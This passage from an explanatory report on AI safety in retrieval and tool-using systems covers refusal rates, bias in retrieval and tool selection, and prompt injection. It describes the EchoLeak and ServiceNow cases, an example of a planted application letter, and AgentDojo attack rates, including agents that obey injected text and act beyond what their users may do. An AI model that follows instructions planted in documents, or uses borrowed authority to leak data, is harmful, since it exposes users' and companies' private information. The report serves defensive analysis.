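
### Models trained to search

The agents in these studies were general models with a search tool attached. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model specifically to search. The model attempts a task many times, and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe*, trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B this way. The reward depended on correct answers to factual questions and on the format of the output, but not on whether a query was harmful.

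After search training, the models largely kept refusing harmful requests. On 299 such requests, with search over a local copy of Wikipedia, the trained Qwen scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for the version without search training. Llama scored 97.1, compared with 96.2. With web search, Qwen scored somewhat lower than its comparison model, at 91.1 against 95.8. The refusals evidently came from the earlier training to follow instructions, because models that received search training without it scored below 43.

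These results appear to conflict with the fall in refusals that Yu and colleagues found. One possible explanation is the timing of retrieval. The search-trained models nearly always began with an explicit refusal, before retrieving any text. Qwen often then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the act. In the agent condition of the Nawal study, by contrast, the model was instructed to fetch the page before doing anything else.

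A model that refuses a request in its answer may still have issued harmful searches. Of the queries Qwen issued, 18.7% were harmful with the local collection and 23.4% with the web. More than half of Llama's were harmful, but it issued only 23 local and 21 web queries across all 299 requests. A search supplier may therefore receive harmful queries that a check on the final answer would miss. Yang and colleagues also found that deliberate attacks could lower refusal rates by up to 60%. They call for training that rewards safe searches as well as correct answers.

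### How much weight the numbers can bear

Automated judges produced most of these scores because there were too many answers for people to read. Yu and colleagues compared ratings from the automated judge Prometheus with human ratings on 50 examples per category. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.86 for bias, 0.75 for harmfulness and 0.79 for refusals. They acknowledge that the judge may be biased towards certain styles of answer and underestimate subtle stereotypes.

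Nawal and colleagues checked more thoroughly. Two people rescored 400 answers without knowing the model or the condition. GPT-4o's agreement with the main human rater was 0.74, close to the 0.79 between the two people. Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored about 800 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on whether the score was at least 3 in 92.1% of cases. Where the two judges disagreed, neither gave consistently lower scores. The large effects are therefore unlikely to come from one judge's bias. The checks give less assurance about a difference of 0.19 on a five-point scale, especially when three of the eight models show the opposite effect.

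A more serious limit is that most of the models tested were small and open, and all the named versions date from 2025 or earlier. The few larger commercial models in the Nawal study showed weaker effects. Without a page, Claude Sonnet scored 1.00, o4-mini 1.08 and GPT-4 1.37, so they refused nearly everything. A warning page raised their scores by only 0.07 to 0.09. The increase was larger for DeepSeek-V3 (0.22), Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61). DEFER helped five of these six models but made DeepSeek-V3 worse by 0.37. Together with the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this suggests that strong refusal training can contain most of the effect, but that a commercial model does not necessarily resist it. Operators can't assume that percentages from a model with 3 billion parameters apply to a frontier model of 2026, so they need to test their own model with their own tools switched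 on.

Such a test also has to use the operator's real prompts, because a small change of wording can alter whether a model refuses. In the Nawal study, the control condition contained only the request, while the others asked the model to answer "based on" a page. Existing collections of attacks may not be suitable either. An and colleagues found that several established methods of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour, worked less well on models with retrieval than on models without it, so a system with retrieval can pass because the test was unsuited to it.

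### What prompts and filters achieved

The easiest defence to add is a better prompt. Yu and colleagues instructed their agents to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before each search, and to check each answer for bias and accuracy before giving it. These prompts recovered between about 40% and 55% of the lost refusals, which is a large gain from a few sentences of instruction. Average refusals did not return to 87% in any set-up, however, so the paper is strictly right to conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the decline. The prompts recovered less of the lost bias score, between a quarter and about a third. The effect was also unreliable. With the safety prompt, GPT-4o-mini's refusals on the first harmfulness test fell from 85% to 76% in the Wikipedia set-up.

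Nawal and colleagues tried a safety classifier called Llama Guard as a filter at several places. When it checked pages before the model read them, it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the act and 18.8% of the pages that opposed it. Flagging more of the opposing pages would hardly be an improvement, since a filter that blocks safety warnings also blocks legitimate research into the subject.

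Changing the form of the page didn't solve the problem either. The average score stayed 0.58 above the control condition when the researchers replaced full pages with summaries, and 0.88 above when they supplied only the passages that best matched the request, as many RAG systems do. Both methods keep the text relevant to the request, so we would expect them to fail if relevance is the main cause.

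Filtering the finished answer worked much better. After filtering, 5.1% of answers in the agent condition still scored 3 or more, compared with 3.6% in the control condition. Adding DEFER reduced that gap from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points. However, the filter wrongly flagged between 21% and 25% of harmless answers. The test used only harmful requests, so that rate could be quite different for a recruiter's ordinary questions, and an operator would have to measure it before deciding whether staff could work with the filter.

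An answer filter also has to check the pages an answer cites, not only its text. *When Search Goes Wrong* (2026), a study of red-teaming for models with web search, found that harmless-looking questions can lead a system to cite unsafe or unreliable pages even when its own text appears safe.

The remaining option is to judge the request and the page together. Llama Guard intercepted 86.1% of the harmful pairs this way and none of the 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers kept the same pages and replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise, it intercepted only 35.0%, so it was mostly reacting to the request. In the recruiting example, it might well stop an explicit request to screen out future parents, but let the same recruiter through if she first asked for a summary of the guidance and then for interview questions based on it.

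## How bias enters through sources, search and the choice of tools

Retrieved text can affect whom an answer favours as well as whether the model refuses. Researchers call answers biased when they consistently favour one group, viewpoint or supplier for reasons unrelated to the task. Bias can enter a tool-using system at four points. A source may hold much more information about some people than about others. The retriever, the software that chooses which documents reach the model, may rank one group's documents higher. The model may choose one tool or supplier more often than others that do the same job. It may also use the results unevenly, for example by relying more on a document that fits a stereotype.

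### How researchers measure it

No single number covers all four entry points, and some of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of measure.

| Measure | What it compares | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Group score | Items favouring one group and items favouring the other | Sources, rankings, answers |
| Stereotype score | The model's probabilities for a stereotyped word and an alternative | Answers |
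| Change rate | Results before and after someone adds a demographic term | Rankings, answers |
| Selection distance | Actual choices and an even spread | Tools and suppliers |

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) use the group score for every part of a system. The score is the number of items favouring one group minus the number favouring the other, divided by the total, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If 30 of 100 retrieved documents are about women, 60 about men and 10 about neither, the score is (30 − 60)/100 = −0.30.

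The stereotype score comes from sentences with a blank and two candidate words, such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" to describe a chess player. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, calculate it as

max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word)).

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means the model assigns the stereotyped word ten times the probability of the other word. A preference for the other word counts as zero, so opposite preferences do not cancel out. The score can also fall simply because added text has made the model's prediction less certain.

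### Retrieval has made answers both more and less biased

In an early study, *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B which of two Wikipedia entries, one about a woman and one about a man, was relevant to a topic. When both were relevant, men's share of the answers exceeded women's by 0.015 without retrieval and by 0.022 with the simplest form of retrieval. The gaps with the other four retrieval methods were also tiny, ranging from 0.020 in favour of men to 0.024 in favour of women.

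When neither entry was relevant, the effect was larger. The gap favoured women by 0.065 without retrieval and by 0.169 with simple retrieval, and four of the five retrieval methods widened it. Simple retrieval also cut the share of correct answers from 52% to 22%. These results show that retrieval can widen a gap between groups, but not that it usually does.

*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reached a stronger conclusion. According to Parihar and Cheng's summary, retrieval made answers less fair even after careful curation had removed biased content, because the models became more confident in biased answers. In one of the paper's tests, the model is prompted to answer multiple-choice questions from the supplied context and to choose the option closest to "unknown" if it does not know. Even a neutral document gives the model something to answer from, which could make it less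 likely to choose "unknown". If this causes the unfairness, better curation would not remove it.

Parihar and Cheng object that some earlier studies retrieved documents of only one or two sentences. They gave Llama-3-8B five passages of about 250 words each, from either Wikipedia or a sample of general web text, and found the opposite effect. The table shows the average stereotype scores.

| How the model answers | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web text |
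|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

When the model answered directly, retrieval lowered the bias score by about 15%. The score fell in nine of ten categories, all except socioeconomic status, and retrieval also reduced bias on two other tests that used different measures. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the tests were repeated, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, given the agreement across categories and tests.

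When the model reasoned step by step before answering, retrieval raised its overall bias score by 23% to 27%. Scores also rose in seven of the ten categories with both Wikipedia and web text. Parihar and Cheng nevertheless claim that the benefit of retrieval persists under reasoning, because bias became less closely correlated with other features of the text. For instance, its correlation with negative regard (disparaging language about a group) fell from 0.51 to 0.29 with Wikipedia and 0.18 with web text. But correlations can weaken even when bias increases, as happened here.

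The cause of the increase is less certain. About 75% of the words in the model's reasoning also appeared in the retrieved documents, which is consistent with the model building its argument from them. But this is weak evidence, since documents and reasoning on the same subject would share words anyway.

### A linear relation between documents and answers

Kim and colleagues offer a way to make sense of such mixed results. They asked questions that a man's or a woman's name could answer equally well, such as one about a famous athlete who broke several records, and political questions with a liberal and a conservative option. They then retrained an embedder, the small model that turns texts into numbers so that a retriever can compare them, to produce versions with different leanings. They connected 20 versions for each subject to six language models. The lean of the answers followed a nearly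 straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

Here R is the group score of the answers, E is that of the retrieved documents, and L is that of the model when it answers without documents. The sensitivity s is how strongly a change in the documents affects the answers, and ε covers other influences, such as whether a document is relevant.

For example, on the gender questions, where negative scores favour men, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.52 by itself, the ordinary embedder scored −0.25, and the two together scored −0.62. The answers were balanced only when the embedder scored +0.38, which means retrieving roughly 69 documents about women for every 31 about men. A neutral retriever would have left the answers leaning towards men because the model itself does. These figures imply that the answers moved almost one for one with the documents, with a sensitivity of about 0.98 (0.62 divided by the distance from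 −0.25 to 0.38).

Other combinations were less responsive. The same calculation for political questions gives about 1.0 for Llama 405B, 0.6 for Llama 8B and 0.1 for Gemma 27B. Changing the documents would hardly affect Gemma's answers, but they were already close to the political centre.

This model covers one retrieved document, whereas most systems supply several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore give each position in the list its own weight:

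R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + ε

To estimate the weights, they divide the documents into two groups and set the probability that each position holds a document from the first group rather than the second. They run the system with many combinations of probabilities, record the lean of the answers, and fit the weights by linear regression. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.5 for the top position and 0.3 for another, and leans −0.2 by itself. If the documents at both positions score −0.4, the predicted answer score is −0.20 − 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.52. Raising the document score at the top position to +0.4 and the other to 0 would bring the predicted answer score to zero.

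The political predictions for new combinations accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation. The gender predictions were less reliable, and for Gemma with five documents they accounted for only 40%. The weights differed between models and subjects, and a few were negative, so an operator would have to estimate them for its own system.

### Why the studies disagree

The results for Llama 3.1 8B in the Zhao study show how much bias depends on the collection. A negative score means a bias towards liberal views in the first row and towards men in the second.

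| Subject | Model alone | Collection | Top-ranked document | Answers with one document | Answers with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −0.72 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Gender | −0.07 | −0.49 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.66 |

With the same model and retriever, retrieval more than halved the political lean but made the gender lean about eleven times as large. The political documents were more balanced than the model, while the gender documents were much less balanced. Ranking increased the lean further, from a score of −0.49 across the collection to −0.80 among the top-ranked documents. A study that tested only one of the two topics would have missed that retrieval can either reduce or increase bias.

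Refusals also affect the comparison. Without retrieval, Mistral-7B had a perfect bias score of 0 only because it refused every gender question. Retrieving one document reduced refusals to 0.9% and produced biased answers, with a score of −0.78. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise reading the bias score together with the share of questions the system answers.

The choice of model and measure can reverse a result even when the collections are the same. When Parihar and Cheng repeated their stereotype test on Mistral-7B, the score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web text. On their two other tests, retrieval mostly reduced Mistral's bias. They suggest that comparing the probabilities of two words may be unusually sensitive to phrasing in the retrieved text. Yu and colleagues found that bias scores fell, indicating more stereotyped answers, but they used a different measure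 and agents that chose their own searches.

Model size may also matter, but the evidence shows no simple pattern. The largest Llama followed the political documents most closely, which helps if the documents are balanced but hurts otherwise. Most of the other models in these studies had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so, as with refusal rates, operators have to test their own systems. The linear relation suggests measuring the lean of the documents, of the model alone and of the two together.

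### Adding one demographic term

Group scores are averages over many questions. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, 2025) instead tests whether a single irrelevant detail changes what the system retrieves. The study made 21 versions of each of 100 short texts, adding a different term for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each version. For each text, the system retrieved four online comments, and a small model judged whether the text was positive, negative or neutral.

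The number of toxic comments among the four changed in 599 of the 2,100 cases, or 28.52%. This count includes decreases as well as increases, and it misses cases in which the system retrieved different comments but the same number of toxic ones. Race terms accounted for 47% of the changes and sexual orientation for 29%, although these shares depend partly on how many of the 21 terms belong to each category.

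The final judgement changed in 17.95% of cases with Mistral-7B, 30.19% with Llama-3.2-3B and 33.00% with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B. All three models used the same retriever, so the differences arose in how they used the text. Race terms caused the most changes at both stages. Oliveira and colleagues conclude from this that the retriever is the main cause of the changed judgements, but a model that reacted directly to the race term in its input would produce the same pattern. A tester could separate the two effects by changing either the term or the retrieved comments while keeping the other fixed.

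The rates also do not separate sensitivity to demographics from sensitivity to wording. Adding any word to a query changes its numerical representation and may bring up different documents. Operators testing their own systems should therefore also try neutral additions of similar length, such as "a person who owns a bicycle", and treat only the excess over that baseline as evidence of demographic bias.

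### What corrections to retrieval cost

Balancing a source, the most obvious remedy, is not enough by itself. The political collection in the Zhao study contained equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, yet with ordinary retrieval the answers of all four models still leaned liberal, with scores between −0.135 and −0.47. Kim and colleagues point out that removing documents to balance a collection also removes the knowledge in them. Filtering out openly biased documents is still worthwhile for other reasons, but *No Free Lunch* suggests that it may not make the answers fair.

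An operator can instead retrain the retriever to have a bias that counters the language model's. In the Kim study, the ordinary embedder scored 0.526 on a standard test of its top result's relevance. The versions that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, practically the same. The versions for political balance scored between 0.481 and 0.526, a loss of up to about 9%. On a separate set of factual questions, light retraining reversed the embedder's bias with little loss of accuracy, while heavier retraining reduced accuracy. The right amount of bias differs between language models, so changing the model may mean retraining the retriever again.

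Re-ranking leaves the retriever as it is and changes the order of its results. The method of Zhao and colleagues, called FARO, gives each candidate document an adjusted score:

relevance − c × w × a

Here w is the weight of the position, a is +1 or −1 depending on the document's group, and c is the strength of the correction. FARO tries 81 values of c and keeps the most relevant ranking whose predicted answer score is within 0.1 of zero. When the researchers ran the chosen rankings, the actual score was within that limit in 17 of 24 combinations of model, subject and number of documents.

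The loss of relevance depends on how many suitable documents exist. Zhao and colleagues report relevance on a scale where 1 means the most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 the least. For Llama with two documents, FARO changed the gender score from −0.80 to +0.02, with a relevance of 0.89. For Qwen with three documents, it changed the political score from −0.47 to +0.05, with a relevance of 0.81. The study did not measure accuracy, because both answers to each test question were acceptable. On questions with one right answer, a less relevant document could lead to more mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that the most accurate retrieval method was not the fairest in any of their eight settings.

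Both corrections also need a target. A target of zero is reasonable when both answers are equally good, but Zhao and colleagues note that it is not a general requirement for other questions. The target also applies only across a whole set of questions, so a system could name a man in half its answers and a woman in the other half and still choose badly in every case.

### Choosing among equivalent tools

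A model may have to choose which tool will supply a document before it retrieves one. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models choose evenly among tools that do the same job. They assembled ten sets of five interchangeable services, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each set. They ran each request five times, reordering the list so that every service appeared at the top once.

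Their measure is the total variation distance from an even spread. They take the absolute difference between each service's share of the calls and an equal share, add up these differences, and halve the total. If one of five services receives 60% of the calls and the others 10% each, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, which means 40% of the calls would have to go to a different service for the spread to be even.

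For the seven models tested, the distance between services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and the distance between positions in the list ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models often favoured services near the top of the list when no service stood out. Shuffling the list can even out this effect but not a preference for a particular service. Several models also favoured the same services, so a supplier that one assistant overlooks may lose business from many others too.

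The best predictor of a service's share of selections was how closely its description matched the wording of the request. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved about 34% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices on average. Training data can also create a preference. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of references to one language-detection service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation in selection, so rewriting the descriptions would not remove all the bias.

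The proposed remedy is to have a smaller model list every tool that can do the job, then choose one at random. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool (its precision was 99.6%), but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two tools were suitable. The method also adds a model call to each request and treats all suitable tools as equally good, so it gives up the benefit of choosing a more accurate supplier when there is one.

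This study concerns fairness between suppliers and does not show that the choice of tool disadvantages any group of people. That choice could do so if the suppliers treat groups differently. For example, a model that keeps choosing a scoring service that gives older applicants lower scores would pass that bias on, even if it chose the service only for its well-worded description.

### The recruiting assistant's search and scoring service

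Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to search the web for two equally able analysts. One worked for a firm that publishes staff profiles and the other for a firm that does not, so the web contains more about the first. The search service may then rank pages about a namesake above the second analyst's only conference talk, and the model may take the lack of results as evidence that the second analyst has achieved less. The recruiter would see only a stronger summary of the first analyst and a weaker one of the second.

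The company can examine these steps separately with invented applicants. To test the model, it can store a fixed set of pages, change only the applicant's name throughout, and compare the summaries. To test the ranking, it can send the search service pairs of queries that differ in one detail and compare the results, using neutral changes as a baseline. Differences in web coverage are harder to test this way because an invented applicant has no history online. The company can instead count how many usable pages the search finds for real applicants with similar careers.

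Bias may enter before the scoring vendor calculates anything. If the assistant summarises each application before sending it, it may leave out a qualification for one applicant and include it for another. The company can check for this by comparing the summaries with the full applications. To test the vendor's scoring, it can send identical applications under different names. To test how the assistant uses the result, it can hold the score at 31 and vary only the name. If the recommendation changes, the assistant is at fault, because the score stayed the same.

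If the company adds a second scoring vendor, choosing between the two at random would be fair to the vendors but not necessarily to applicants, because two people with identical applications could receive different scores from different vendors. It would be better to compare the vendors beforehand and use the same one for every applicant to a vacancy. The operator can fix that choice in code so that the model never makes it.

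Corrections to retrieval are less useful here. Re-ranking requires several suitable documents to choose from, and a search for one named person may return only two or three. Ranking one group's applications higher to offset the model's bias would also conflict with the company's equal treatment rule as written. For routine screening, the safest option is probably to turn off web searches about individual applicants and have the assistant use only the applications. The company would lose a quick way to check claims such as a publication or a professional licence, so it could let the assistant search only for the claimed fact and run the same check for every applicant who makes a similar claim.

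## Instructions hidden in retrieved data and misuse of the system's authority

The retrieved documents described so far caused harm by accident. In prompt injection, an outsider deliberately writes text to control the model that reads it. This is much more serious when the model has tools, because the outsider's instructions can lead to actions that only the operator or its staff have permission to take.

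### Why a model may follow a document

All parts of a model's input reach it as one text. Markers usually show where each part begins, but the model takes account of them only because of its training. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Conventional software often has one. For example, an application can send a database a fixed query separately from the values a user typed, so the database never runs those values as commands.

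Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions in documents, but a model that ignored all of them would be less useful. A recruiter, for example, may well ask the assistant to follow the interview procedure in the staff handbook. The model therefore has to infer from context whose instructions to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection, in which instructions arrive through data or tools rather than from the user, is not a technical problem that developers can solve and move on from.

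### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing file. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

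Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers added the permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

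Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a system to be free of confused deputy attacks. They related this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns how untrusted data influences trusted operations.

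Text injected into a tool-using AI system's input can make the system use its own authority to carry out an attacker's request. This is harder to prevent than the compiler's mistake. Tymshare's programmers could in principle find every line of code that wrote to a file, but a model generates each tool call from its whole input, and the call doesn't record which words led to it. The attacker also doesn't need an account, only a way to put text where the model will read it.

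Prompt injection and the confused deputy can occur separately, and neither is the same as a harmful user request or an ordinary mistake.

| Problem | Who wants the outcome | Example with the recruiting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful user request | The user | A recruiter asks for help rejecting older applicants |
| Model error | Nobody | The assistant confuses two people with the same name and emails the wrong one |
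| Prompt injection alone | The author of the text | A web page makes the assistant write its summary in an odd tone |
| Confused deputy alone | The user | A recruiter asks for a salary she may not see, and the assistant's account retrieves it |
| Both together | The author of the text | An application letter makes the assistant email salaries to the applicant |

Malicious user requests and injected instructions need different remedies. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise requests that are harmful in themselves, but "email this file to this address" is an ordinary request when it comes from the recruiter. The same request in the applicant's letter is wrong because the applicant has no right to make it. Developers therefore test for the two problems separately. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 30% of openly malicious tasks from users, and that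 injected instructions succeeded in 33% of cases on a different test.

### An application letter with an instruction in it

Suppose an applicant adds an instruction to her letter for any AI system reading it to send her the salaries of the team she hopes to join. A recruiter asks the assistant only to summarize the letter. The instruction could then fail at any of six points before it takes effect.

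1. The inbox accepts the letter. A detector could flag the passage here, though it may miss it.
2. The application copies the whole letter into the model's input. It could instead send the letter to a separate model that has no tools, which might write a distorted summary but could not send anything.
3. The model reads the passage and requests the team's salaries. Better training might have led it to ignore the passage.
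4. The operator's code receives the database query. Summarising a letter does not require the staff database, so a policy engine that knew the task could block the call.
5. The database returns the salaries because the assistant's shared account may read them. If the assistant used the recruiter's own access, and she could not see salaries, the database would refuse.
6. The model requests an email to the applicant. The policy engine could block all outside email once a salary has entered the conversation, or the recruiter could notice the unexpected message if she has to approve it.

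The defences at the first and third points have to recognise or resist the instruction, which the attacker can reword until it works. At the other points, the operator can limit what the system does without knowing whether the letter contains an attack. These limits are therefore more dependable, provided the operator has set them correctly.

Restrictions on tool calls do not help if a passage in the applicant's letter merely tells the model to recommend the applicant, because the assistant is allowed to recommend people. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hotel listing tells the model always to choose that hotel. In recruiting, following such an instruction would break the equal treatment rule without breaking any access rule. The company could detect this by comparing the assistant's summary with the letter, or by running the assistant again with the passage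 removed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions, and Copilot could later retrieve that email while answering one of the employee's questions. Copilot might then send internal information to the outsider. The vulnerability is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

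The data belonged to the employee and the company, and could include anything in Copilot's input, such as files or earlier messages. Copilot used the employee's authority to search the mailbox and documents for them. No check reliably prevented text from outside the company from determining what Copilot did with text from inside it. Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected resources, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

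The attack got past several Microsoft safeguards, including a classifier for injected instructions. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend least privilege and access rules based on where data came from, as well as better filters. The software developer Willison (2025) notes in a blog post that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. He identifies three conditions that together make such theft possible, all of which the recruiting assistant meets: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

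Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. INCIBE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to take any action, as SC Media reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

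### Cooperating agents in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task. AppOmni, a security company, tested this feature with a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The user put instructions in a ticket he created. When an administrator's agent processed that ticket, it called in a more capable agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data to an outside address.

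The data was in a ticket that the user could not have opened himself. The agents acted with the administrator's authority because Now Assist agents normally have the rights of whoever starts them, not those of the person who wrote the text. No person had to approve the more capable agent's actions before it read and changed records, because the agents' tools were running without the "supervised" execution that ServiceNow offers. The company's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests and did not prevent the attack.

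### A flaw or a configuration choice

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. It did not change this behaviour but updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni agrees that the attack depended entirely on settings that customers control.

This is arguably a configuration choice. An agent that acts with its user's rights is usually safer than one that uses a single powerful account for everybody. Customers also differ in what they want to automate, and a company that finds approvals too slow for routine tickets may accept some risk. An administrator who wants more control can require approval for sensitive actions or put agents that read outside text in a separate team from those that change records.

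However, several of the settings that made the attack possible were defaults. AppOmni found that agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined one team and could find each other, often without the administrator realising it. A setting is hardly the customer's choice if the customer did not know about it. The attack also bypassed an access rule that the platform enforces when a person tries to open the ticket directly.

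In EchoLeak, by contrast, Ravia says that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, and Microsoft treated it as a flaw and fixed it for every customer. In these two cases, whether the attack was labelled a flaw depended largely on who could prevent it. That is a sensible way to decide who should fix the problem, but it does not measure harm, because both attacks could give people information they had no right to read. Vendors should arguably answer for unsafe defaults, and customers for the changes they make to safe ones. An operator that only installs patches would still have been exposed to the ServiceNow attack.

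Both companies that found these problems sell protection against them, so they had an incentive to stress the danger. The central facts do not depend on their word alone, because Microsoft issued a patch and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

### How AgentDojo measures the risk

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a widely used test of whether injected instructions can take control of an AI agent. It has four simulated workplaces with 74 tools in total. Each workplace has ordinary user tasks, such as counting today's appointments, and attacker goals, such as obtaining a security code by email. The test pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace.

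| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The test has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In each pair, the attacker's text is somewhere an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email.

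Ordinary code checks the simulated workplace afterwards to see whether the attack succeeded, for instance whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another model as the judge because the injected text might deceive it too. They report three measures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during one, and the attack success rate, which is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. The attack success rate counts only complete success, so it can understate the harm. One goal required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information. No attack achieved both, though the agent often did one.

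In the original tests, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases with the most effective single attack text, and more often when the attacker could pick the best of several texts for each task. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones could not complete the attacker's task even when they tried. The pattern is no longer that simple. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models without added defences and found attack success rates from zero to more than half. They also moved the same text from a tool's result to the tool's description.

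| Model | Text in a tool's result | Text in a tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

The averages are similar, but 35 of the 78 pairs of models switched order when the text moved. An operator that chose Gemini-3-Flash over GPT-4.1 for its resistance to malicious documents would have chosen the model far more likely to obey a malicious connector. Both results matter for the recruiting assistant, because applicants write the letters and the scoring vendor may write the description of its own tool.

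Attack success also varied widely by setting. When the attack text was in a tool's result, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time in the Slack workplace and 10.2% in the office one, which most resembles the recruiting assistant. Sakib and colleagues used one main family of attack texts, so GPT-5.4's score of zero shows only that it resisted those texts, and an attacker who kept trying others might still succeed.

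### What developers reported in 2026

The system cards in which AI developers describe how they tested a new model rarely allow direct comparisons. xAI reported 33% for Grok 4.20 on AgentDojo, which seems much worse than the 5% and 1% that its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave for two versions of the earlier model. The later card does not explain the increase, and the two tests may have used different attacks or settings, so the figures alone cannot show how much less resistant the model became. The table of contents in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a test of jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's refusals, but no test of prompt injection.

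VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

These figures show that the success rate of one attempt is a poor guide to the danger from a persistent attacker. They also show that attempts are not independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed about 98% of the time within 20 attempts. Some attacks must therefore be much harder than the average suggests, and repeating them helps little.

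According to VentureBeat's comparison of 2026 safety documents, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against prompt injection in four settings and reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks through connectors, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.x. A low published attack success rate may therefore reflect an easier test, and a developer that publishes no rate has not shown that its model is safe.

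### How common real attacks are

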